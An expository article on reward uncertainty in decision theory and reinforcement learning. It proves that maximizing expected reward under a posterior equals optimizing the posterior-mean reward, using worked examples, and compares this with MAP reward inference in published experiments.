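# Why maximizing expected reward under a posterior over rewards means optimizing the posterior-mean reward

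## Acting for someone whose preferences are uncertain

A reward function assigns each state or action a number measuring how good it is for the person served. Artificial intelligence researchers use reward functions to specify what a machine should do, and decision theorists use the similar utility function to describe what a person prefers. In both fields, the agent often doesn't know the right function. A doctor advising a patient has some evidence about what the patient wants but no complete statement of it, and a robot carrying coffee past its owner is in the same position. The agent can respond by keeping a probability distribution over candidate reward functions and choosing the plan with the highest expected reward under that distribution. A short proof shows that, under several conditions, this agent ranks its plans exactly as it would if it were certain that the right reward function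 was the probability-weighted average of the candidates.

Finding out a person's true utility function usually demands too much of them. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) considers advice to pregnant women about testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests raised the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one was more accurate and doctors could perform it earlier. Clinicians had often applied one "universal" utility function to every patient, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. In the paper's model, the best choice depended heavily on each woman's attitude to a miscarriage and to having a child with Down's syndrome.

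Asking each woman for her own utility function is difficult because there are so many outcomes to cover. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, counted 108 distinct outcomes in the same problem, and 66 after simplifying it and dropping the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours, and practitioners said that inconsistent answers became much more likely after the first few questions. People also struggle to state their own trade-offs without time pressure. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

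### What will happen, and how good it would be

Ordinary decision theory handles uncertainty about outcomes rather than about preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but having to carry an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it at home has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

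The encyclopedia entry then changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes keep their order and the forecast stays the same, but leaving the umbrella is now the better choice, with an expected utility of 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it. Suppose a friend packing the walker's bag does not know which set of utilities describes the walker. The friend is then unsure both whether it will rain and how much the walker would mind getting wet. A better forecast would reduce only the uncertainty about rain.

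Chajewska and Koller observed that traditional decision theory uses probabilities to describe the situation and utilities to describe preferences, but ignores uncertainty about the utilities. They proposed treating a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable. A decision then has an expected utility under each candidate utility function, and the agent can average these expected utilities over the candidates. Boutilier calls this average "expected expected utility" because it takes a second expectation, over utility functions.

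### Policies, returns and features

Whether to take an umbrella is a single decision. The standard model for an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model also has a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

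A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. It may include chance, for example by tossing a coin between two actions. The return of a policy under one reward function is the total discounted reward that it collects on average:

return = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through, and E is the average over everything random along the way. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

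Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is linear in features. Features are measurable properties of a state, such as whether the car has just hit another one or whether it is in the middle lane. Each feature has a weight that says how much it counts, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists the weights. The weights stay the same throughout the journey, so they can come out of the average:

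return = w · E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations of the policy π, meaning the average discounted total of each feature under π. If a policy puts the car in the middle lane only at the first and third steps, and γ is 0.9, the middle-lane entry of μ(π) is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81.

This product separates the two uncertainties. The randomness in traffic and other drivers' behavior goes into μ(π), which depends on the policy and on how the world works, and the person's tastes go into w. Two passengers on the same drive share one μ(π) but may get very different returns from it. If an agent knows how traffic behaves but not what its passenger prefers, it can compute μ(π) for any policy and is missing only w.

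Linearity is less restrictive than it may seem, because the designer is free to choose the features. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, then any reward function on a finite set of states is linear in the features. Abbeel and Ng did something similar in one experiment, dividing a 128 by 128 grid into 64 regions and giving each region its own feature. Linearity is more restrictive when the list of features is short and omits something the person cares about.

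### From evidence to a posterior

An agent has to learn about w from the person, and one source is watching what the person does. The inference from behaviour to reward goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that behaviour seldom singles out one reward function. In their example an expert in a small world of four states repeatedly takes an action which, from one of those states, leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and on to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any of the three would explain why the expert acts this way. They concluded that the learner should infer a probability distribution over reward functions, and they obtained it from Bayes' rule:

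P(R | evidence) = P(evidence | R) × P(R) / P(evidence)

P(R) is the prior, the agent's distribution over reward functions before it sees the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when the agent knows nothing, and one that peaks at zero when most states probably matter little. P(evidence | R) is the likelihood, the chance that the person would have behaved as they did if R were their reward function. The left side is the posterior, the agent's distribution after it sees the evidence.

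The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. For demonstrations, Ramachandran and Amir assume the probability that the expert picks action a in state s is proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. α represents confidence in the expert's skill. At α = 0 the expert picks at random, so the demonstrations give no evidence about the reward. When α is very large, a single action that is bad under some reward function almost rules that function out.

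How the world responded to the expert's actions drops out of the calculation. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat the workings of the environment as known and the preferences as unknown, and show that the probabilities of the observed state changes appear both above and below the line in Bayes' rule and so cancel. Where the expert happened to land by luck is no evidence of what the expert wanted. (In a model like Ramachandran and Amir's, the learner still has to know how the world works in order to compute Q\*.)

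Comparisons are often easier to collect than demonstrations. The person sees two options and says which is better, and the usual model of the answer is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the two are equally good, each has an even chance. An advantage of 1 for A raises its chance to about 0.73, and an advantage of 3 raises it to about 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train simulated robots and Atari players from human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The paper compares the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Its model also allows a 10% chance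 that the rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. The formula has since become the default for fitting reward models to human preferences about language model outputs, as *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) notes.

Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward predictors to resampled data and averaged them, rather than computing a posterior. A Bayesian learner multiplies the same kind of likelihood by a prior. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, do this to adapt generative models to individual users, who choose between pairs of outputs such as summaries of radiology reports. The unknowns are the weights that a user puts on a list of quality scores, plus a "temperature" that controls how closely the user's choices follow those scores.

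More answers do not always reduce uncertainty. Shen and colleagues show that a set of comparisons bears directly on the weights only through the ways in which the compared outputs differed. If no pair differed in some feature, the answers cannot directly show how much the user cares about it. Demonstrations also leave gaps. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen. The person steers well clear of the stove but is less careful about the distance to other people, which leaves the weight on that distance underspecified. Their robot then asks for comparisons on only the neglected features.

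### The courier example

A smaller example has the same structure. A courier can choose among three routes for delivering parcels to a customer. The two features that matter are the minutes a route saves compared with the ordinary road and the metres of the customer's garden it crosses. The courier is certain that each minute saved has weight 1, but is unsure of the weight on each metre of garden. That weight is 0 if the customer does not mind at all, and −4 if the customer minds a great deal, in which case each metre crossed cancels four minutes saved.

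A single comparison could have led the courier to think one garden weight more likely than the other. Suppose the courier began with even odds between weights of 0 and −4, and the customer, asked about two past deliveries, preferred the one that was three minutes quicker but crossed one more metre of the garden. If the weight is 0, the preferred delivery was better by 3, and the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a probability of 0.95. If the weight is −4, it was worse by 1, and the probability is 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the weight is 0 is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or about 0.78. If the customer had preferred the slower delivery, it would have been about 0.06.

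The courier's posterior gives probability of about 0.8 to a garden weight of 0 and about 0.2 to a weight of −4. Real systems often store their beliefs this way, as a finite list of candidate weight vectors, each with a probability. The learner in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) is one example.

| Route | Minutes saved | Metres of garden | Reward if garden weight is 0 (probability 0.8) | Reward if garden weight is −4 (probability 0.2) |
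|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 5 | 10 | −10 |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Long | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The entry of −10 for Short, for instance, is 10 − 4 × 5. Both reward columns use the same unit, the value of one minute saved, which is an assumption that matters. Each delivery is a single choice, so there is nothing to discount, and the two feature columns are the feature expectations of the three routes. These entries can also be averages. If traffic made Short save 6 minutes on half of all days and 14 on the rest, its entry for minutes saved would still be 10, and so would its expected reward under a garden weight of 0.

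The courier knows all of this and has to set off now, without asking the customer anything more. If the customer does not mind about the garden, Short is the best route. If the customer does mind, Short is by far the worst, and Long is one point better than Middle. Middle is not the best route in either case. Which route should the courier take to give the customer the highest expected reward?

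## The result and its proof

The courier should take Middle, which has the highest expected reward even though it isn't the best choice under either garden weight. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, compared with 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 for Short and 5 for Long, which has the same reward under both weights.

A shorter calculation gives the same three scores. The average garden weight is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8. A colleague who was certain that the weight was −0.8 would score Short at 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 6, Middle at 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 7.2 and Long at 5. The courier is sure that the weight is not −0.8, but gives every route the same score as the colleague, so both choose Middle. Their agreement does not depend on the numbers in the example.

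### The theorem

Let J(π, R) be the return of policy π under reward function R, and let P be the agent's posterior over reward functions. The posterior-mean reward R̄ gives each state the average of the numbers that the candidates give it:

R̄(s) = E_P[R(s)]

The subscript P means the average is over the posterior. If the posterior gives R₁ probability p and R₂ probability 1 − p, then R̄(s) = pR₁(s) + (1 − p)R₂(s).

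The theorem assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, that nothing it observes while carrying out its policy is evidence about R, and that the averages involved are finite. Then, for every policy π,

E_P[J(π, R)] = J(π, R̄)

The left side is the score that an uncertain agent gives π, and the right side is the score that an agent certain of R̄ would give it. Because the equation holds for every policy, both agents give each policy the same score and therefore rank the policies identically. A policy thus has the highest expected return under the posterior exactly when it is optimal for R̄. This holds for any set of available policies, whether it contains three delivery routes or all the policies that a particular neural network can represent.

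When the reward is linear in features, the proof takes five lines. There are k features, and w̄ is the list of average weights.

| Line | E_P[J(π, R)] equals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E_P[w · μ(π)] | Return is weights times feature expectations |
| 2 | E_P[w₁μ₁(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π)] | Definition of the product |
| 3 | E_P[w₁]μ₁(π) + … + E_P[w_k]μ_k(π) | An average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and constants come outside |
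| 4 | w̄ · μ(π) | Definition of w̄ |
| 5 | J(π, R̄) | R̄(s) = w̄ · φ(s), so w̄ holds the weights of R̄ |

The key step is line 3, which splits up the sum. This is valid even when the weights are correlated. For example, the courier might think that customers who care about their garden usually care about noise too. That belief makes it more likely that a noisy route across the garden will annoy the customer on both counts, but if the average weights stay the same, no route's expected reward changes.

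We can take μ(π) outside the average only if it is the same whichever weights w are correct, so the theorem assumes that the agent gets no evidence about w while acting. If the courier could see the customer frowning from a window and turn back, the number of metres of garden crossed would depend on how much the customer minded. The feature expectations would then vary with w, and line 3 would fail.

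The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. Chajewska and colleagues needed it in 2000 to give medical advice when a patient's utilities were uncertain, and they called the answer "easy (and well-known)". Expected utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes' utilities, so averaging over utility functions only replaces each utility with its mean. The adviser can therefore solve a standard decision model using the mean utilities as if they were the patient's own.

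### Rewards that are not linear in features

Ramachandran and Amir proved the result for agents that act repeatedly. Their proof does not use features and covers any reward function on a finite set of states.

Fix a policy π. Let T be the table of its transition probabilities, so that the entry for s and s′ is the chance of moving from s to s′ under π. Let V be the list of returns, one for each state in which the agent might start. The return from a state is the reward there plus γ times the average return from the next state, which in matrix form is V = R + γTV. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γT)V = R, where I is the identity matrix. Since γ is less than 1, the matrix I − γT has an inverse, and

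V = (I − γT)⁻¹R

The inverse depends on the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor, but not on the reward. Each row gives the average number of visits to every state from one starting state under the policy, with later visits discounted. The expected return from a starting state is therefore the sum of the states' rewards, weighted by these visit counts.

For example, suppose a policy starts in state A and alternates between A and B, with γ = 0.5. The discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3 for A and 0.5 + 0.125 + … = 2/3 for B. Suppose also that two reward functions are equally likely. One gives 6 in A and 0 in B, and the other gives 0 in A and 6 in B. The policy's returns under them are 8 and 4, which average 6. The posterior-mean reward is 3 in each state, so the return under it is 4/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 3, which is also 6.

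The five-line proof also works with states in place of features and visit counts in place of feature expectations. If the reward depends on actions too, the sum runs over pairs of states and actions. The reward function can be arbitrarily complicated, because the proof uses only the numbers it assigns. For example, it could be a neural network that takes in a camera image and doesn't rely on a short list of features.

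This makes planning much easier, because an agent that is uncertain only about the reward can average its candidate rewards once and then solve a single ordinary planning problem. For an agent that holds a belief over entire Markov decision processes, including their dynamics, finding the best policy is generally intractable, according to *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011). Averaging the rewards can still take some effort. Ramachandran and Amir found the posterior mean hard to derive by algebra even with a flat prior, so they averaged a large sample of reward functions drawn from the posterior.

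### Continuous states and infinite averages

The position of a robot arm varies continuously, so there is no finite matrix to invert. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extended the theorem to this case. Their proof starts from the fact that the expected return is an average of averages. The inner one runs over the paths the agent might take through the states, and the outer one over reward functions. Swapping them puts the average over reward functions next to the reward:

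E_P[ E_π[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … ] ] = E_π[ E_P[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … ] ] = E_π[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … ]

Here E_π is the average over paths under policy π. A standard result in analysis, Fubini's theorem, permits the swap if the discounted sum is measurable (a technical condition that ordinary functions meet) and is integrable, meaning that its absolute value has a finite average over reward functions and paths together:

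E_P[ E_π[ |R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + …| ] ] < ∞

Schwarzer and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that a single constant c bounds the absolute value of the rewards under every candidate, and that either γ is less than 1 or the rewards stop after a fixed number of steps. If γ is less than 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed c/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

Boundedness is a stronger condition than the proof requires. A normal distribution over the weights allows weights of any size, but the average size of a weight is still finite. With bounded features and γ below 1, the discounted sum of absolute rewards also has a finite average, so the swap is valid.

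The theorem can fail when the posterior has heavier tails. Suppose the courier's posterior puts probability 1/2 on a garden weight of −2, 1/4 on −4, 1/8 on −8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities contributes −1 to the average weight, so the average is minus infinity. Short and Middle then both have an expected reward of minus infinity, so the courier cannot rank them by expected reward, even though Middle beats Short under every candidate. Each candidate assigns finite rewards to all three routes, but no single bound covers every candidate.

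Schwarzer and colleagues wanted the theorem because their method never computes a posterior. They train a neural network to minimize squared error on examples of behaviour for which the true reward is known. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the output approaches R̄. By the theorem, an agent that plans with this output loses nothing by not having the full posterior.

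They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it at a goal position. The demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. Three methods based on imitating the demonstrations made no progress. The method did worse when the training examples missed regions that the policy later explored, because the network's estimate there could contain false peaks. The theorem doesn't rule out such errors, since it applies to the true posterior mean and not to a poor approximation of it.

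### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the theorem to a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. In one version, the two take turns during a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase. By their Theorem 2, the robot's best policy in deployment is the one optimal for the mean of its posterior. They describe this as a "straightforward extension" of Ramachandran and Amir's result. Theorem 2 relies on the robot acting alone in deployment, because the robot then gets no more observations about the reward.

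Their example is about office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 describes how much the human prefers paperclips to staples, and making p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human goes first and can make only two items. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. At the start, the robot considers all values of θ equally likely. It also knows the human's rule, which is to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each in between. (The paper goes on to ask whether a different rule would teach the robot more.)

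If the human makes two staples, the posterior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1/3, with mean 1/6. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot can find the mean reward by putting this mean into the formula. The mean reward is 5/6 × 90 = 75 for making 90 staples, 50 for making 50 of each, and 1/6 × 90 = 15 for making 90 paperclips.

| What the robot has seen | Possible values of θ | Mean of θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
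|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 0 to 1/3 | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 2/3 to 1 | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

A robot that has seen nothing makes 50 of each, although the human would probably choose something else. Making 90 staples is better when θ is below 4/9, and making 90 paperclips is better when θ is above 5/9, so 50 of each is best only in the ninth of the range between them. The robot chooses 50 of each because it is worth 50 whatever θ is, while each of the other options has an expected value of 45.

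### Posteriors with the same mean

A robot that has seen one of each item knows more than a robot that has seen nothing, since it has ruled out two thirds of the possible values of θ. Yet the two robots give all three options identical scores. This follows immediately from the theorem, because the posterior enters the right-hand side only through R̄. Any two posteriors with the same mean reward function therefore rank all policies the same way.

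The courier example shows that the worst case can get much worse without changing the expected reward. If the courier's posterior instead gives a garden weight of −8 a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 0 a probability of 0.9, the average weight is still −0.8. Short's worst case falls from −10 to −30, but its expected reward is still 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. Middle and Long stay at 7.2 and 5.

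With an average garden weight of m, the three routes score 10 + 5m for Short, 8 + m for Middle and 5 for Long. Short is best if m is above −0.5, Long is best if m is below −3, and Middle is best in between. If the courier is unsure whether the weight is 0 or −4, Short is best when the probability that the customer minds is below 1/8, and Long is best when it is above 3/4. Between those probabilities, the courier takes Middle, the route that suits a customer with moderate feelings about the garden, despite believing that this customer's weight is either 0 or −4.

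Linearity gives the same shortcut when the weights are known and the features are uncertain. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) deals with decisions that affect several business metrics, such as revenue and inventory spending. Decision-makers specify the trade-offs between metrics, but the size of each effect is unknown. When the loss is linear, the analyst can compute a decision's expected loss from the posterior mean of the effects, instead of drawing many samples of the effects and averaging the resulting losses. The variances and correlations of the effects do not change the result.

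### Expected regret

A decision maker may care less about total reward than about how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Regret measures this shortfall. For a policy π and a reward function R, it is the return of the best policy for R minus the return of π. Since the agent doesn't know R, it can average the regret over its posterior:

expected regret of π = E_P[ max J(π′, R) ] − E_P[ J(π, R) ] = E_P[ max J(π′, R) ] − J(π, R̄)

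The maximum is over all available policies π′, so the term that contains it does not depend on π. The policy with the lowest expected regret is therefore the one with the highest return under R̄.

| Route | Regret if garden weight is 0 (probability 0.8) | Regret if garden weight is −4 (probability 0.2) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Long | 5 | 0 | 4 |

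Someone who always knew the right route would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, and each expected regret in the table is 9 minus the route's expected reward. Even the best choice has an expected regret of 1.8, because no route is best under both weights. Any policy's expected regret is the expected regret of the best choice under the agent's beliefs, plus the difference in expected return between that choice and the policy. For Short, that is 1.8 + 1.2 = 3. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general form of this split, which also holds when the dynamics are unknown.

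The spread of the posterior affects the regret but not the choice. A robot that has seen one of each item and a robot that has seen nothing both make 50 of each. Averaged over θ, the first robot's expected regret is about 3.3 and the second's is about 17.8. If the human makes two staples, the expected regret is zero even though the robot still doesn't know θ exactly, because making 90 staples is the best option for every θ below 1/3.

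In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) use both facts to decide which mazes a human expert should solve for a learner. They look for a maze where the lowest expected regret of any policy is high. By the corollary, the policy with the lowest expected regret is the optimal one for R̄, so the learner does not have to search for it separately. They also prove that if the lowest expected regret is zero in every available maze, then planning with R̄ gives an optimal policy in all of them. Regret is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is zero under every candidate reward with positive probability.

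Ramachandran and Amir stated their theorem in terms of regret and claimed slightly too much. They compute a policy's regret from each starting state and combine these regrets with a p-norm. The proof works for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the regrets, but its last step fails for p = 2, where the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely reward functions. Policy A has regrets of 1 and 0 from the two states under one reward function, and 0 and 1 under the other. Policy B has regrets of 1 and 1.1 under one reward function, and no regret from either state under the other. A's average regret is 0.5 from each state, while B's is 0.5 and 0.55, so A is better under the mean reward. But the average 2-norm of the regrets is 1 for A and about 0.74 for B, so B is better by that measure.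 The problem disappears if the agent has a single starting state, or fixed probabilities for where it starts, because its regret is then one number.

The corollary also depends on averaging the regret over the candidates. It does not cover an agent that minimizes its largest possible regret, or one that minimizes the level that regret will stay below with, say, 90% probability. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2024) use the second criterion in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, and they find that choosing at random between several actions can lower that level considerably. Random choice never lowers the expected regret below that of the best single action, because the expected regret of a coin toss between two routes is the average of the two routes' expected regrets.

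### Five premises

Whether an agent should plan with its posterior-mean reward depends on five premises, so it can follow the proof and still be wrong to plan this way.

1. The posterior is sound. The equation holds for any probability distribution, including a badly mistaken one. If the courier's probability of 0.8 that the customer does not mind ought to have been 0.2, the best route was Long, and correct averaging will still have led the courier to Middle.

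2. The candidates share a scale. Multiplying a reward function by ten does not change how it ranks policies, but it makes the function count ten times as much in the average. In the courier example, both candidates measure reward in minutes saved.

3. The agent averages the correct quantity, which is the reward that each state receives. An average of some other quantity, such as a parameter that affects the reward in a nonlinear way, can lead to a different policy. Unknown dynamics and penalties on the policy also complicate what the agent has to average.

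4. The agent is risk-neutral. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) includes a proof that a decision maker whose utility is linear in welfare ranks policies by their posterior means alone. The ranking can change if the decision maker would give up some expected welfare for a more certain result.

5. No further evidence about the reward will arrive in time to affect what the agent does. This is true of the robot in the deployment phase, which acts alone. It would not be true of a courier who could telephone the customer before reaching the garden gate.

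## The posterior mean against the most probable reward, and against a wrong posterior

An agent with a posterior could instead plan for the most probable reward function, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward. In the courier example, the MAP reward has a garden weight of 0, so a courier who plans with it takes Short, whose expected reward is 1.2 lower than Middle's.

The MAP courier also ignores how close the odds are, and crosses the garden whether the probability that the customer doesn't mind is 0.51 or 0.99. A courier who plans with the posterior mean takes Short only when that probability is above 7/8.

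Under the agent's own posterior, the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward has the highest expected return, so planning with the MAP reward can at best tie with it. Yet Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommended the MAP reward, and it gave better policies in most of their experiments. This doesn't contradict the theorem, partly because their experiments broke its conditions and partly because they wanted something it doesn't guarantee.

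### The five-state chain

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many that conflict with the expert's behaviour, so the mean can conflict with that behaviour too. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the argument.

The example has five states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The other always takes it to the first state. The true reward is 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the fifth and 0 in between, and the best policy is to try to move right in every state. The learner knows that the three middle rewards are 0 and has to infer the two end rewards from demonstrations by an expert who makes the best choice in every state. Its prior for each end reward is a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the true value and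 cut off at 0 and 1.

The optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward chooses the wrong action in the first state, one that returns to the same state. With a uniform prior, it also chooses the wrong action in the second state. The MAP reward yields the expert's policy under both priors.

This mistake greatly lowers the agent's return. An agent that stays in the first state forever has a return of 1. If a move off either end of the row leaves the agent where it is, the expert's policy has a return of about 2.1 from the same state. Under that assumption, moving right from the first state is worthwhile only if the fifth state's reward is at least 3.9 times the first's.

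The prior favours the MAP reward over the mean reward. Choi and Kim describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward, but this is true only before the normal distributions are cut off at 0 and 1. After the cut-off, the distribution centred on 0.1 has a mean of about 0.47 and the one centred on 1 has a mean of about 0.54, but their peaks stay at 0.1 and 1. So before any demonstration, the most probable reward is exactly right, while the mean reward makes the two end states almost equally good.

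The likelihood matters even more. Choi and Kim show that a reward function makes a given policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. If every candidate satisfies these inequalities, so does their average. The posterior mean can therefore fall outside this set only if the posterior gives some probability to reward functions outside it. Here it does, because Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood allows for an expert who sometimes errs. A learner certain that the expert had acted optimally in every state would rule those reward functions out, and its posterior mean would make the expert's policy optimal.

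If the expert might have erred, departing from the expert's policy can be right. By the theorem, optimizing the posterior-mean reward gives the best average return when the prior and likelihood are correct, but this is a different goal from recovering what the expert would do. The courier who takes Middle has the highest expected reward but is certain to depart from the choice of an expert who knew the customer's taste. Short matches that choice with probability 0.8, so it is better for someone who wants to match the expert as often as possible.

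### Grids and a racetrack

Choi and Kim also compared the two rewards on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells, divided into square regions with one weight each. They drew the true weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1, limited to between −1 and 1. The learner received ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal expert. Loss is the expert policy's return minus the learned policy's return, both under the true reward. Each figure is an average over ten data sets.

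| Number of weights | Mean, true Gaussian prior | MAP, true Gaussian prior | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 144 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Choi and Kim wrote that MAP was "consistently better" in both loss and distance from the true weights, but this wasn't so with the uniform prior. There, MAP had a much higher loss than the mean with 64 weights, and the mean was closer to the true weights at all four sizes. With the true prior, MAP did better every time, but only the margin with 36 weights looks large. The other three are 0.13 or less.

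That case can't reflect the long-run performance of a correct posterior mean. When the true weights come from the learner's prior and the likelihood is right, no other use of the same data gives a lower average loss. In that case, the mean's loss was about fourteen times MAP's and was higher with the true prior than with the wrong one.

Sampling error is one plausible cause. Choi and Kim estimated the mean by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through reward functions that visits the more probable ones more often. Every step required solving a new planning problem, and the walk took much longer to settle than their gradient search for the MAP reward. They give no results for the mean with 576 or 1,024 weights. The exact posterior mean has the lowest expected squared distance from the true weights, yet with the true prior the computed mean was slightly farther away than MAP at every size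 (0.86 against 0.83 with 36 weights, for instance). This is only a hint of sampling error, because the table gives distances rather than squared distances.

The likelihood was also wrong, because it allowed for mistakes that the simulated expert never made. This leaves too much probability on reward functions that the demonstrations should have ruled out. And with only ten data sets, one run could account for most of the average loss. If nine runs had a loss of 0.16, a single run with a loss of about 21 would bring the average to 2.21.

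Chance is a weaker explanation for the second experiment, a simulated car race, where nearly all the differences in driving behaviour were statistically significant. The expert valued reaching the goal at 1 and high speed at 0.1. It needed 20 steps to finish, compared with 25 for the MAP policy and 33 for the posterior-mean policy. Both learners overestimated the value of high speed about threefold, but the mean did so slightly more. (With a second expert, who preferred low speed, both did well.)

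However, Choi and Kim chose this reward function themselves, and their prior peaked close to it, at a weight of 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else. The theorem concerns the average over all the reward functions that the prior allows, so the mean need not beat MAP on each one. MAP should do best when the true reward is close to the prior's peak.

### Five Atari games

A later comparison used Bayesian REX, a method that learns from ranked recordings of play. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) introduced the method, and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) revised it. A neural network turns each game screen into about 65 features, and random sampling then produces 100,000 or more weight vectors that fit the rankings. The researchers trained one game-playing agent on the mean of these samples and another on the most probable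 sample.

| Game | Mean, 2019 | MAP, 2019 | Mean, 2020 | MAP, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 |

MAP scored higher than the mean in four of five games in 2019, but the mean scored higher in three of five in 2020. Between the two versions, the researchers changed how they trained the features and scaled the weights, and those changes seem to have mattered more than the choice between mean and MAP. Several gaps are small compared with the spread of scores within a game. In Beam Rider in 2020, the two averages differed by 366 points, while scores had a standard deviation of about 2,000. These results don't settle which reward is better in practice.

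### The optimizer's curse

The posterior mean has another advantage when an agent picks the best of many options. Suppose there are ten options whose true values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The agent sees an estimate of each, equal to the true value plus independent standard normal noise. The highest estimate averages about 2.18, but the true value of that option averages only about 1.09. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the option with the highest estimate is usually one whose noise was positive.

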